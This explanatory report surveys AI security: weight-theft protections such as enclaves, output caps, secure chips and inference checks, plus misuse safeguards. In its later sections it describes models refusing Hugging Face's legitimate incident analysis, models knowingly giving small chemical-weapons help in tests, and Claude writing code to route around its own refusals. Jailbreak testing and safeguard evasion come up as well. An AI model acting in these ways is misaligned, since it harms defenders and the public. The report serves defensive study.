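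One of the two chosen projects was a small-scale version of a research environment under extreme security. The other was a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which protects against someone secretly altering the model but not against theft. Both had produced working prototypes by October.

Anthropic's main near-term security goal, "leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems by July 1, 2027, more than three years after RAND's study. In May 2026 the company moved people from the moonshot projects to this work and postponed the first phase of the secure environment from May 15 to September 30. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centers and for its computing platforms, according to Anthropic's list of updates.

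RAND's claim that most of the measures were feasible "given prioritization" holds up reasonably well for controls that a company can install around existing work, such as egress limits, hardware keys and approval by a second person. It looks too optimistic for measures that change how researchers use models every day. But no company is known to have given the whole list top priority for a year, so the record is better evidence of companies' choices than of what was feasible.

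### Why the work is late

Lack of money is the least convincing excuse for not finishing these protections within a year. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and that about 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale in October 2025. Experienced security engineers are probably scarcer than money. Anthropic had to slow down its moonshot projects when it wanted to speed up its general improvements.

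Lost research speed is a more serious reason. A single hour's wait for approval is trivial, but a large research team might wait hundreds of times a month, and rivals that skip the wait get ahead. Most of Anthropic's work on the secure environment went into measuring this slowdown. The essay recommends asking employees how stricter rules would affect their work. Their answers could reveal less disruptive ways to get the same protection, and could also show that some of the habits they like best are among the least secure.

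Growth makes every measure harder to finish. A company that doubles its staff and data centers during a one-year project ends the year with twice as much to protect. Anthropic added its October goals because it is building more of its own data centers. Growth is still no excuse for connecting a new data center before its security controls work, because the company could keep its most dangerous models off the new servers until then.

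The lack of outside pressure may matter most, because a company under no deadline can always put off the other problems. According to the essay, there was no sign that the government would force companies to act. Anthropic hopes its public roadmap will be a "forcing function" that gets departments to cooperate, and says its earlier safety policy did this for the ASL-3 protections. That policy tied the protections to the models that needed them. A commentary on thezvi objects that the current policy lets Anthropic change its roadmap goals and sets no fixed security test before it releases a model. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't carry it out. Missing the July 2027 target would be embarrassing, but nothing in the roadmap would stop Anthropic from releasing its next model.

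## Weight protections that take several years

A company that finished every measure on RAND's urgent list would still be exposed to the strongest states. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Priorities* that an AI company can reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years, using private money. They estimate that SL5 would take five years or more and require active support from national security agencies. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from the government partnerships they recommend. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias from this conflict of interest.

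Suppose a company discovers in testing that its new model can automate AI research, and decides that day to protect it at SL5. Its data center has ordinary walls, which let radio signals out. Its chipmakers chose the chips' security features years earlier, and its engineers have passed only a normal employment check. The company can't change any of this within a few months, however much it spends. It would have to lock the model away unused or run it with weaker protection than SL5.

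### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to prevent that situation. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help companies become able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, who don't necessarily endorse the whole document. This first draft covers only requirements with long lead times. SL5 also needs many ordinary controls, which later versions should map out.

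The dates are ambitious, since five years from Gekker and colleagues' paper would be mid-2031. But Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, SL5 will probably arrive after that point if nothing changes.

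The draft's 43 requirements adapt entries from a NIST catalog of security controls. They fall into five areas.

| Area | Main requirements | What has to start years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to the internet, and a separate "Weight Enclave" for systems that touch the weights | Deciding where to train, because each enclave has to fit inside one facility |
| Buildings | Shielded, alarmed rooms based on the rules for US intelligence facilities | Choosing sites, design and construction |
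| Chips | AI chips that protect the weights even from the server they sit in | Agreements with chipmakers before they finish their designs |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, with only the top level allowed into secure areas unescorted, and always in pairs | A vetting and monitoring program, legal advice and possibly agreements with the government |
| Suppliers and outside data | Inspection of parts, checks on suppliers, and quarantine for all incoming data | Finding alternative suppliers, and research on detecting malicious data |

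The isolated network has an outer zone, where researchers do most of their work, and one or more enclaves that hold the weights. Researchers write new code to run on the model in the outer zone. The code must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it can enter an enclave, where nobody may write or change code interactively. If the model designs its own experiments, they run on confined machines in the outer zone, away from the weights.

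Data from outside stays in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. This screening is the weakest part of the design. An attacker could plant text in training data that makes a model misbehave later, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

The rooms need shielding because computers leak information through radio emissions. Racks that process the weights need a second layer of shielding, which cuts signals across a wide range of frequencies to a ten-billionth of their power. This also guards against a model sending hidden messages by varying its machine's emissions.

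The network has no public side, so a model inside it can't serve customers. RAND's 2024 version of SL5 made an exception for serving customers. Thiergart and colleagues leave out that exception because they expect companies to earn more from their most valuable models by using them for internal research.

### A physical cap on outgoing data

Everything an enclave sends to the outer zone passes through hardware with a fixed maximum speed. No command can raise that limit, so it holds even if all the monitoring fails to detect a theft.

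The company calculates the cap from the size of the model and how long a theft should take. The draft does not set a figure. For a 2-terabyte model that a thief can compress to a tenth of its size, a cap of about 10 kilobits a second would make the theft last five years. That cap still allows roughly 300 tokens a second, or 20 million words a day, which is plenty for people to read. But a service that produces 100,000 tokens a second for customers would need over 300 times as much.

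A company can save capacity by processing results inside the enclave. It could remove the model's intermediate reasoning, send out a summary of a thousand measurements, or let the model send only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the outer zone then carry out.

Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. This shifts some risk to the drives and the people who carry them, and it may rule out training one model at several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates over fast connections. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites could swap drives once a day for some kinds of training, but call the idea speculative.

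The cap works only because weights are much larger than the answers a company needs. It gives little protection to a small model, and none to a research idea that fits in a paragraph.

### Chips that keep the server out

The main computer in a server, called the host, normally controls the server's AI chips and can read their memory, so anyone who takes over the host can copy the weights. Confidential computing already closes much of this gap, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips the protection still depends on the host's processor.

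Thiergart and colleagues want a chip that controls access to its own memory:

1. The chip starts up only with software that its manufacturer signed, and proves to the sender of the data what it is running.
2. Encrypted data arrive through the host, which doesn't have the key.
3. The chip blocks the host from the part of its memory that it will use, and only then decrypts the data.
4. The chip runs code that carries a valid signature and refuses anything else. It encrypts whatever it sends to neighboring chips.
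5. It encrypts the results before it lets the host reach that memory again.

Even with signatures, a hijacked host could call approved operations in an unusual order, so that individually harmless steps add up to copying the weights. To prevent this, the chip could refuse any sequence that the company hasn't approved. Or the company could replace many small operations with a few large ones and check that no combination of them can leak data. It is an open question whether either method suits all the work researchers do with weights.

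The chip also needs protection against someone who opens it, because the weights have to be readable inside it during calculations. It might erase its secrets when it detects tampering. None of these features can be added after the design goes to the factory, so buyers have to write them into contracts while the chipmaker is still designing the chip, and then test a sample of the finished chips. A single AI company may have little influence over a chipmaker's plans, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will exist in time.

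### A sealed module for running the model

The enclave protects a model by keeping it away from customers. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a device that might give a model's weights similar protection while letting the model answer outsiders. The module resembles the hardware that banks use for encryption keys, which performs calculations with a key without ever releasing it.

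The developer would first check that the module is genuine and correctly configured, then load the weights into memory that can be written only once. Customers' requests would go into a separate memory area. The module could perform only the fixed operations needed to run a model, so it would have no general command for copying memory. A second, independent circuit would raise an alarm if it detected an invalid operation. The module could also erase its contents if someone tried to open it.

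Even a perfectly secure module wouldn't rule out model extraction, which uses only the model's answers. To make extraction harder, the module could return only the few most likely next tokens, instead of probabilities for every possible token, and add a little random noise. Cryptographers spent decades proving that the banks' devices leak nothing useful, but Gekker and colleagues note that no equivalent research exists for AI models.

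They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to take several years. They suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance, but it didn't make their top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also takes a project's difficulty into account.

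The module would only run finished models. A company would still have to protect the weights during training and whenever researchers change or study them, so it would need an enclave as well.

### Checking answers by recomputing them

A thief who controls a server that answers customers can hide the model's weights in the answers. When the model assigns "big" and "large" nearly equal probability as the next word, the thief can make the server write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The sentence reads normally either way, and an accomplice with a customer account collects the bits.

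*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a way to catch this. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and a program generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, the model should choose the same words. A separate, isolated server can therefore repeat the calculation and compare the results. It reads the finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing it.

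Legitimate answers don't match perfectly, because rounding differs slightly between runs and can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. The check estimates how likely rounding alone is to cause each mismatch, and flags those that are too unlikely. To avoid detection, a thief can use only the few words where rounding could plausibly have changed the choice.

In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this left the thief less than 0.5% of the traffic for carrying out the weights, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. If a service's full traffic could carry out a 1-terabyte model in about one day, the theft would take over 200 days, or about 20 days if the thief could compress the file tenfold.

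The check gives more protection on a service with little traffic. At 100,000 tokens of text a second, a thief who controlled every word could send out a 2-terabyte model, compressed tenfold, in about six days. The same slowdown would stretch that to more than three years. But the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-alarm rates, 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their list of contributions. At the higher rate, a busy service could produce too many alarms for anyone to investigate.

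The method covers only data that leaves through the model's answers, and it fails if the thief also controls the checking server. That server needs the weights too, so the company has one more copy to guard. But the method needs less new hardware than the other protections, and it is useful day to day because it also reveals software bugs that corrupt answers.

### Research ideas can't be locked in one place

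A thief who has the research behind a model, and enough chips and engineers, may be able to build the next models rather than just run the one whose weights were stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", which include model designs, training methods and ways to get more out of a finished model. From 2012 to 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

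RAND lists 44 methods of attack on insights. Most come from its earlier list for weights, and six are new:

- getting an employee to reveal something in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- planting training data that makes a model give secrets away

Experts considered several of the 44 attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that rely on exposed passwords or leaks through former employees, because they depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

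The main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. One team might know how the company prepares its data and another how it trains the model. A spy on either team would then learn only part of the method. RAND defines five levels of protection for insights, based on the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights.

| Level | What it adds for research ideas |
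|---|---|
| 1 | A few extra controls, such as private AI tools for internal tests |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, and exit procedures for people who leave |
| 3 | Formal compartments, labels on documents, no personal devices for AI research, and monitoring for unusual behavior |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments, shielded and soundproof rooms, strict travel rules, and checks on people leaving secure areas |
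| 5 | No one in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, no remote work on insights, separate suppliers for different compartments, and possibly living quarters on site |

A company could protect different assets at different levels, such as its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 if it thinks attackers mostly want the weights. That may often be sensible, because the top levels for ideas interfere with research. A researcher confined to a single compartment can't improve a model by combining an advance in data with one in training.

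### What only governments can supply

A company can check job applicants' references and public records, but it can't search intelligence files for their foreign contacts. Under the SL5 draft, employees fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company rechecks them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state and list it as one of their main open questions. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

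Governments also know things about attackers that companies don't. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service has bought a flaw in a particular network device or is trying to recruit a particular engineer. A company can act on such a warning only if someone there is cleared to receive it.

Only governments and their contractors can buy the network encryption devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the one in the draft. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government has been reluctant to share anti-tamper technology for hardware.

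Another reason for government help is that a company pays the full cost of SL5, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise suffer from a stolen model. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest shared funding or government contracts that reward verified security. They see the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear materials, as a natural place to start.

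### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposes a two- to three-year program in which the White House would coordinate federal agencies. The NSA and CISA would help companies audit their software, while the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Other agencies would fund secure chips and trace where AI hardware and software come from. The government would also develop special screening for staff, which may require changes to employment law. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

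The largest item is a secure data center, which he thinks nobody will build without government support. The project would begin with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. A pilot site could also house a model whose developer learns how dangerous it is only after training it, like the company in the example above. Full-scale sites would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners.

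The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and insiders' credentials. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Intelligence agencies would also set up a program to track threats to AI systems and warn the companies.

The proposal addresses most of the gaps that companies can't fill by themselves, but its schedule looks too short. A feasibility study, a pilot and a huge construction project are hard to fit into three years, and Nevo is also a senior author of the later paper that gives at least five years for SL5. Intelligence warnings and government test attacks could still start much sooner because they don't have to wait for the construction, and Nevo argues that each part of the program is worth doing alone.

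Government ownership would also put the strongest private models in buildings that one government controls. That could make theft less likely but also give officials more power over the companies, so the contracts would have to specify who may use a model and who may shut it down.

### Can any connected system resist a top-priority operation?

Some experts told RAND in 2024 that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. One argument for this view is that the attacker needs only one route, and every connection is a possible route.

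Thiergart and colleagues largely accept this argument and disconnect the network from the outside world. But they allow encrypted links between a company's secure sites, each with at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that one flaw won't break both. They don't know whether even this would protect a long-distance link from a state. A disconnected network can also still be attacked. RAND lists ways into isolated networks, and an attacker can also bribe an employee or tamper with a chip before delivery.

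Defenders of SL5 reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. If a company can stop a state's standard operations, the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations on AI, and a physical cap could delay the benefit of even a successful break-in by years. But a model that can automate AI research may be exactly the kind of target a state would choose for such an operation.

The sceptics are probably right about frontier models that serve the public today. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such an attack, and the sealed module that might change this doesn't exist yet. It is still an open question whether a fully isolated site could withstand one. Nobody has publicly tested such a site against a team with a state's abilities, and a government that had would have reasons to keep the result secret.

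### The cost to research speed

Strict isolation slows researchers down. They can't try a quick change on the model inside an enclave, copy a useful program from the internet or discuss a result on the train home.

Nevo answers that the country should build the tools now and decide later when to use them. Designing a secure chip or a shielded building doesn't slow today's research, and it gives companies a choice they won't otherwise have. This is a strong argument for starting early, but someone has to pay for buildings that may stand partly unused, and researchers have to practice working under the rules if the company wants to switch within six months. A company in a close race may also keep putting off the switch.

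Thiergart and colleagues try to limit how much security slows research by applying the strictest rules only to systems that touch the weights. Researchers and AI agents can still experiment quickly on other systems. This approach helps least with work that needs the weights themselves, such as studying how a model reasons, which is also important for safety.

Few of the experts in RAND's study of research ideas denied that strong security was needed or that it had a cost. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption in a particular company. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans probably know more about what states can do, but their agencies don't have to release a better product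 every few months.

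## Limiting dangerous uses of models served to customers

Securing model weights does not stop customers from asking the model for dangerous help. To limit that misuse, a company has to rely on a series of checks before, during and after each answer. Every check misses some misuse, but different checks miss different cases.

### One request through the layers

Suppose someone opens an account and asks a model to help plan laboratory work on a dangerous virus.

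The company first checks the account. It can compare the customer's name, payment card and location with its lists of banned users and unsupported countries. It doesn't yet know what the customer wants, and it may be wrong about who the customer is. For example, one Claude account that Anthropic investigated in 2026 was a reseller's relay that passed on messages from more than a dozen unrelated people.

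An input classifier then reads the request before the model answers. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content. When the rules change, the company can edit the document and generate new examples. The input classifier is good at stopping openly dangerous requests, but a customer who hides the purpose or spreads the question over several messages has a better chance of getting through.

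Next, the model itself may refuse a dangerous request. It usually understands requests better than a small classifier does, but the customer may try to persuade it to comply. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spyware, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces. Models can also refuse less reliably when they operate a computer than when they answer questions. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some tests of computer use, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons.

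If the model does answer, an output classifier reads the text as it is generated and can stop it partway. The classifier can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, but it can miss an answer that looks harmless without the question. Anthropic has therefore developed an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that paid testers found 13 serious gaps in 695,000 queries against the older arrangement and two in 226,000 against the new one. That is about half the rate, though two gaps are too few for a precise comparison.

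Later, software and staff review the account. They can look at weeks of activity and compare it with other accounts, which may reveal a project that no single message would. The review comes too late to stop the first answers, and it needs stored conversations, which the AI company doesn't keep for business customers with "zero data retention" terms.

Finally, the company can ban the customer and report them to other AI companies or the authorities. A banned customer still has the answers they already received, and a determined one can open a new account under another name.

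### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests would be dangerous, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly. This happens because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to 1.

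A classifier scores each request, and the company blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. In the table below, the middle row repeats the earlier example, and the other two rows show what a stricter or looser threshold might do.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99 of 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
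| Middle | 95 of 100 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Loose | 80 of 100 | 1,000 | 7% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one blocks four more dangerous requests a day, but also 90,000 more harmless ones. A company might accept that tradeoff to avoid helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it would be unreasonable for questions about guessing passwords. Using the same threshold for every subject is therefore a mistake.

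People can't check all the flags either. At five minutes each, the middle threshold would create about 840 hours of reading a day, enough for more than 100 full-time reviewers. Nearly everything they read would be harmless, so they would soon start approving it without checking carefully.

Reviewing accounts instead of requests makes the job manageable. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and staff review only accounts with three or more flags. If the classifier's mistakes fall at random, only about 15 harmless accounts a day will reach that threshold. Five attackers who send 20 dangerous requests each will have about 19 flags apiece, so they will be easy to find. But if attackers use fake accounts or resellers to spread the 100 dangerous requests across 100 accounts, none of those accounts will reach three flags.

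But the mistakes affect some users more than others. A virologist may trigger a biology classifier every working day, so the list of suspicious accounts will contain many virologists. The company needs to know who they are to distinguish them from the other users on the list.

Closing accounts quickly also matters because an attacker can rephrase a blocked request. If the classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and each new wording is an independent try, 14 tries give the attacker about an even chance of getting at least one through.

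Cunningham and colleagues reduce the computation needed for screening by doing it in two stages. A "probe", a simple calculation on the main model's internal signals, checks every exchange. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those signals. Only suspicious exchanges go to a slower classifier. In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

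The paper compares this 0.05% with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but most of that improvement came before the two-stage system. The paper's table lists a rate of 0.073% for a later version of the older design. The saving in computing power is more impressive, since the two-stage system needs about 3.5% as much as that later version. Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests got through.

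### How safeguards have held up in tests

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each question.

In 2025 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked with OpenAI on the safeguards for GPT-5. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's account of its work, describes these safeguards as stronger than those on OpenAI's earlier models. FAR.AI's testers still found a way past every real-time safeguard, and OpenAI addressed the weakness before release.

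Anthropic's two-stage system did better. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious gap, which took 30 hours to discover. They found no universal jailbreak that got all eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants in the bounty program had also failed to find such a jailbreak against an earlier version, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty program's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of security than it appears.

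Getting past the safeguards can also make the model less useful to an attacker. Anthropic studied two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4, and the model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a better jailbreak could preserve more of the model's ability.

The broadest public comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, July 2026), tested models from four companies with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. The test questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, as well as hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one field.

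| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-made | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find rather than its market price. An attacker would still have to assemble the toolkit, although some successful jailbreaks used only parts from public forums and code repositories. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-made jailbreaks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

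The two zeros don't prove that Claude and GPT are secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, which are often more powerful and more expensive. Even for the random attacks, finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI had also tested earlier safeguards for both companies, so the companies may have had more practice against attacks like these. But the contrast with Grok and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

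Safeguards can also improve quickly in one field and stay weak in others. Ten of the expert-made jailbreaks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. For hacking, finding a universal jailbreak at random cost about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

### Anthropic's biology cases

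In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It knew of no private company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform. All the users were working scientists, and the company does not claim they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account.

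The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic still investigated.

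One platform, since discovered, gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used zero-data-retention services to hide the content. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya team's later research papers. The research continued even though the classifier had worked as intended on the original request and the investigation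 had produced useful intelligence.

The second case is better evidence that classifiers reduce uplift. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so all the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic's own estimate is that the help was mostly clerical, which is plausible given how far those models lag behind its best ones.

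In the third case, the classifiers did not block the work. A customer of the reseller's relay spent about an hour having Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated purpose was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, and again the classifier mostly didn't intervene. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, the danger described in its CB-1 threshold. These researchers were experts developing new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists also have commercial reasons to be vague.

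Anthropic then searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These figures don't give a rate of misuse, because Anthropic chose the five cases for being notable and the search covered only one group of users.

In the five cases it disclosed, Anthropic was fairly good at noticing the projects and at keeping its best models out of two of them, but poor at keeping people away. None of the cases shows that a ban ended the underlying research.

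Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models, but the cases support it. A classifier can't reliably infer a scientist's purpose from a technical question, so the company needs information about the scientist.

### A freer model for checked users

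Under vetted access, the public gets a model that refuses a wide range of risky requests, while customers who have proved who they are and what they do get one that refuses less. The company can then set a strict threshold for the public without shutting out security professionals and biologists.

OpenAI has built the most elaborate program for giving vetted users access to cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the program, Trusted Access for Cyber, expanded to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to the model to examine its abilities and safeguards.

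*Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, a guide by the user jakubfras, explains that under Daybreak, individuals verify their identity, organizations apply for access across an approved internal workspace, and security companies apply to a partner program. The partner program could reach the most people. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major security vendors in August 2026. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building the models into products that defenders already use, so a hospital could benefit without applying.

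Anthropic gives different customers access to different models. Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biological research questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and it has safeguards against harmful hacking. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are not available to the general public.

Vetting makes approved accounts a target, since they are worth more to a thief than ordinary ones. It is also only as reliable as whoever does it. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors who helped train its models. When it reviewed those arrangements, it found that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers in its CB-1 category, according to The Next Web.

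Small organizations may also struggle to apply, or not know that they can. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders who lack resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). The sum includes access valued at OpenAI's own prices, so it is hard to tell how much help defenders will get.

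### Refused during an attack

The clearest example of strict safeguards hindering defenders came in July 2026, when closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators analyze the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to SC Media, the investigators had more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to go through, which meant sending the models large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

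Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Using AI agents, Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. The switch also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

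The refusals delayed Hugging Face, but it had the skill to set up an alternative, which a hospital in the same position might lack. Vetted access could have prevented the refusals if the company had arranged it beforehand, but it is hard to apply during a break-in. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own equipment.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He pointed to a single developer's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Sacks is right that a refusal achieves little if an equally capable model will do the job, but his argument fails wherever the restricted model is much stronger than the alternatives. OpenAI and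 Anthropic have good reason to be careful with the abilities that those alternatives lack.

### Why hacking requests are harder to sort

In biology, a company can start by forbidding a fairly narrow set of subjects. Few people have a legitimate need for help with the most dangerous steps, and most of those who do belong to institutions that can vouch for them. When Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, they covered only certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not apply to most biology.

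An attacker and a security auditor might both ask a model to find a flaw in a program and show that someone could exploit it. The auditor has permission to test the program and the attacker doesn't, but the request doesn't show which of them sent it. Defenders also work with real attack code every day, whereas a vaccine researcher doesn't need a working weapon. Because security is also part of ordinary programming, a filter with the same error rate is likely to block far more innocent people in cybersecurity than in biology.

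Speed also matters more in cybersecurity than in biology. Someone watching an intruder move through a network can't wait a day for a person to approve a request, as a biologist planning next month's experiment usually can.

In one respect, though, misuse is easier to limit in hacking than in biology. A website's owner can prove control of the site by placing a file there that nobody else could, and an AI company can then allow security tests on that site alone. No such quick check exists for a scientist's intentions. Biological misuse also becomes much harder to limit once a company looks beyond known weapons, as the toxin cases show. The wider restrictions on Fable 5 will block more dangerous requests, but they will also block many requests from ordinary scientists.

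### Work for a year, and work that will take longer

Companies with weak safeguards could copy better ones within a year. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires a model to withstand the kinds of jailbreak in its test, using defenses that competitors already run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls every weakness it found "fixable", but says the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. A company starting now should need less time because it can learn from published methods. Meeting the standard would protect it only against attacks that are already common.

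A company can also make sure that its safeguards are switched on everywhere by sending every platform a daily test request that is harmless but should trigger the classifier. Such a test would probably have revealed the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day.

Better reporting of jailbreaks mostly requires agreeing on rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic already pays for reports of weaknesses in its classifiers and has an address for reporting jailbreaks, so the complaint applies to some companies more than others. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose researchers would benefit from clearer rules.

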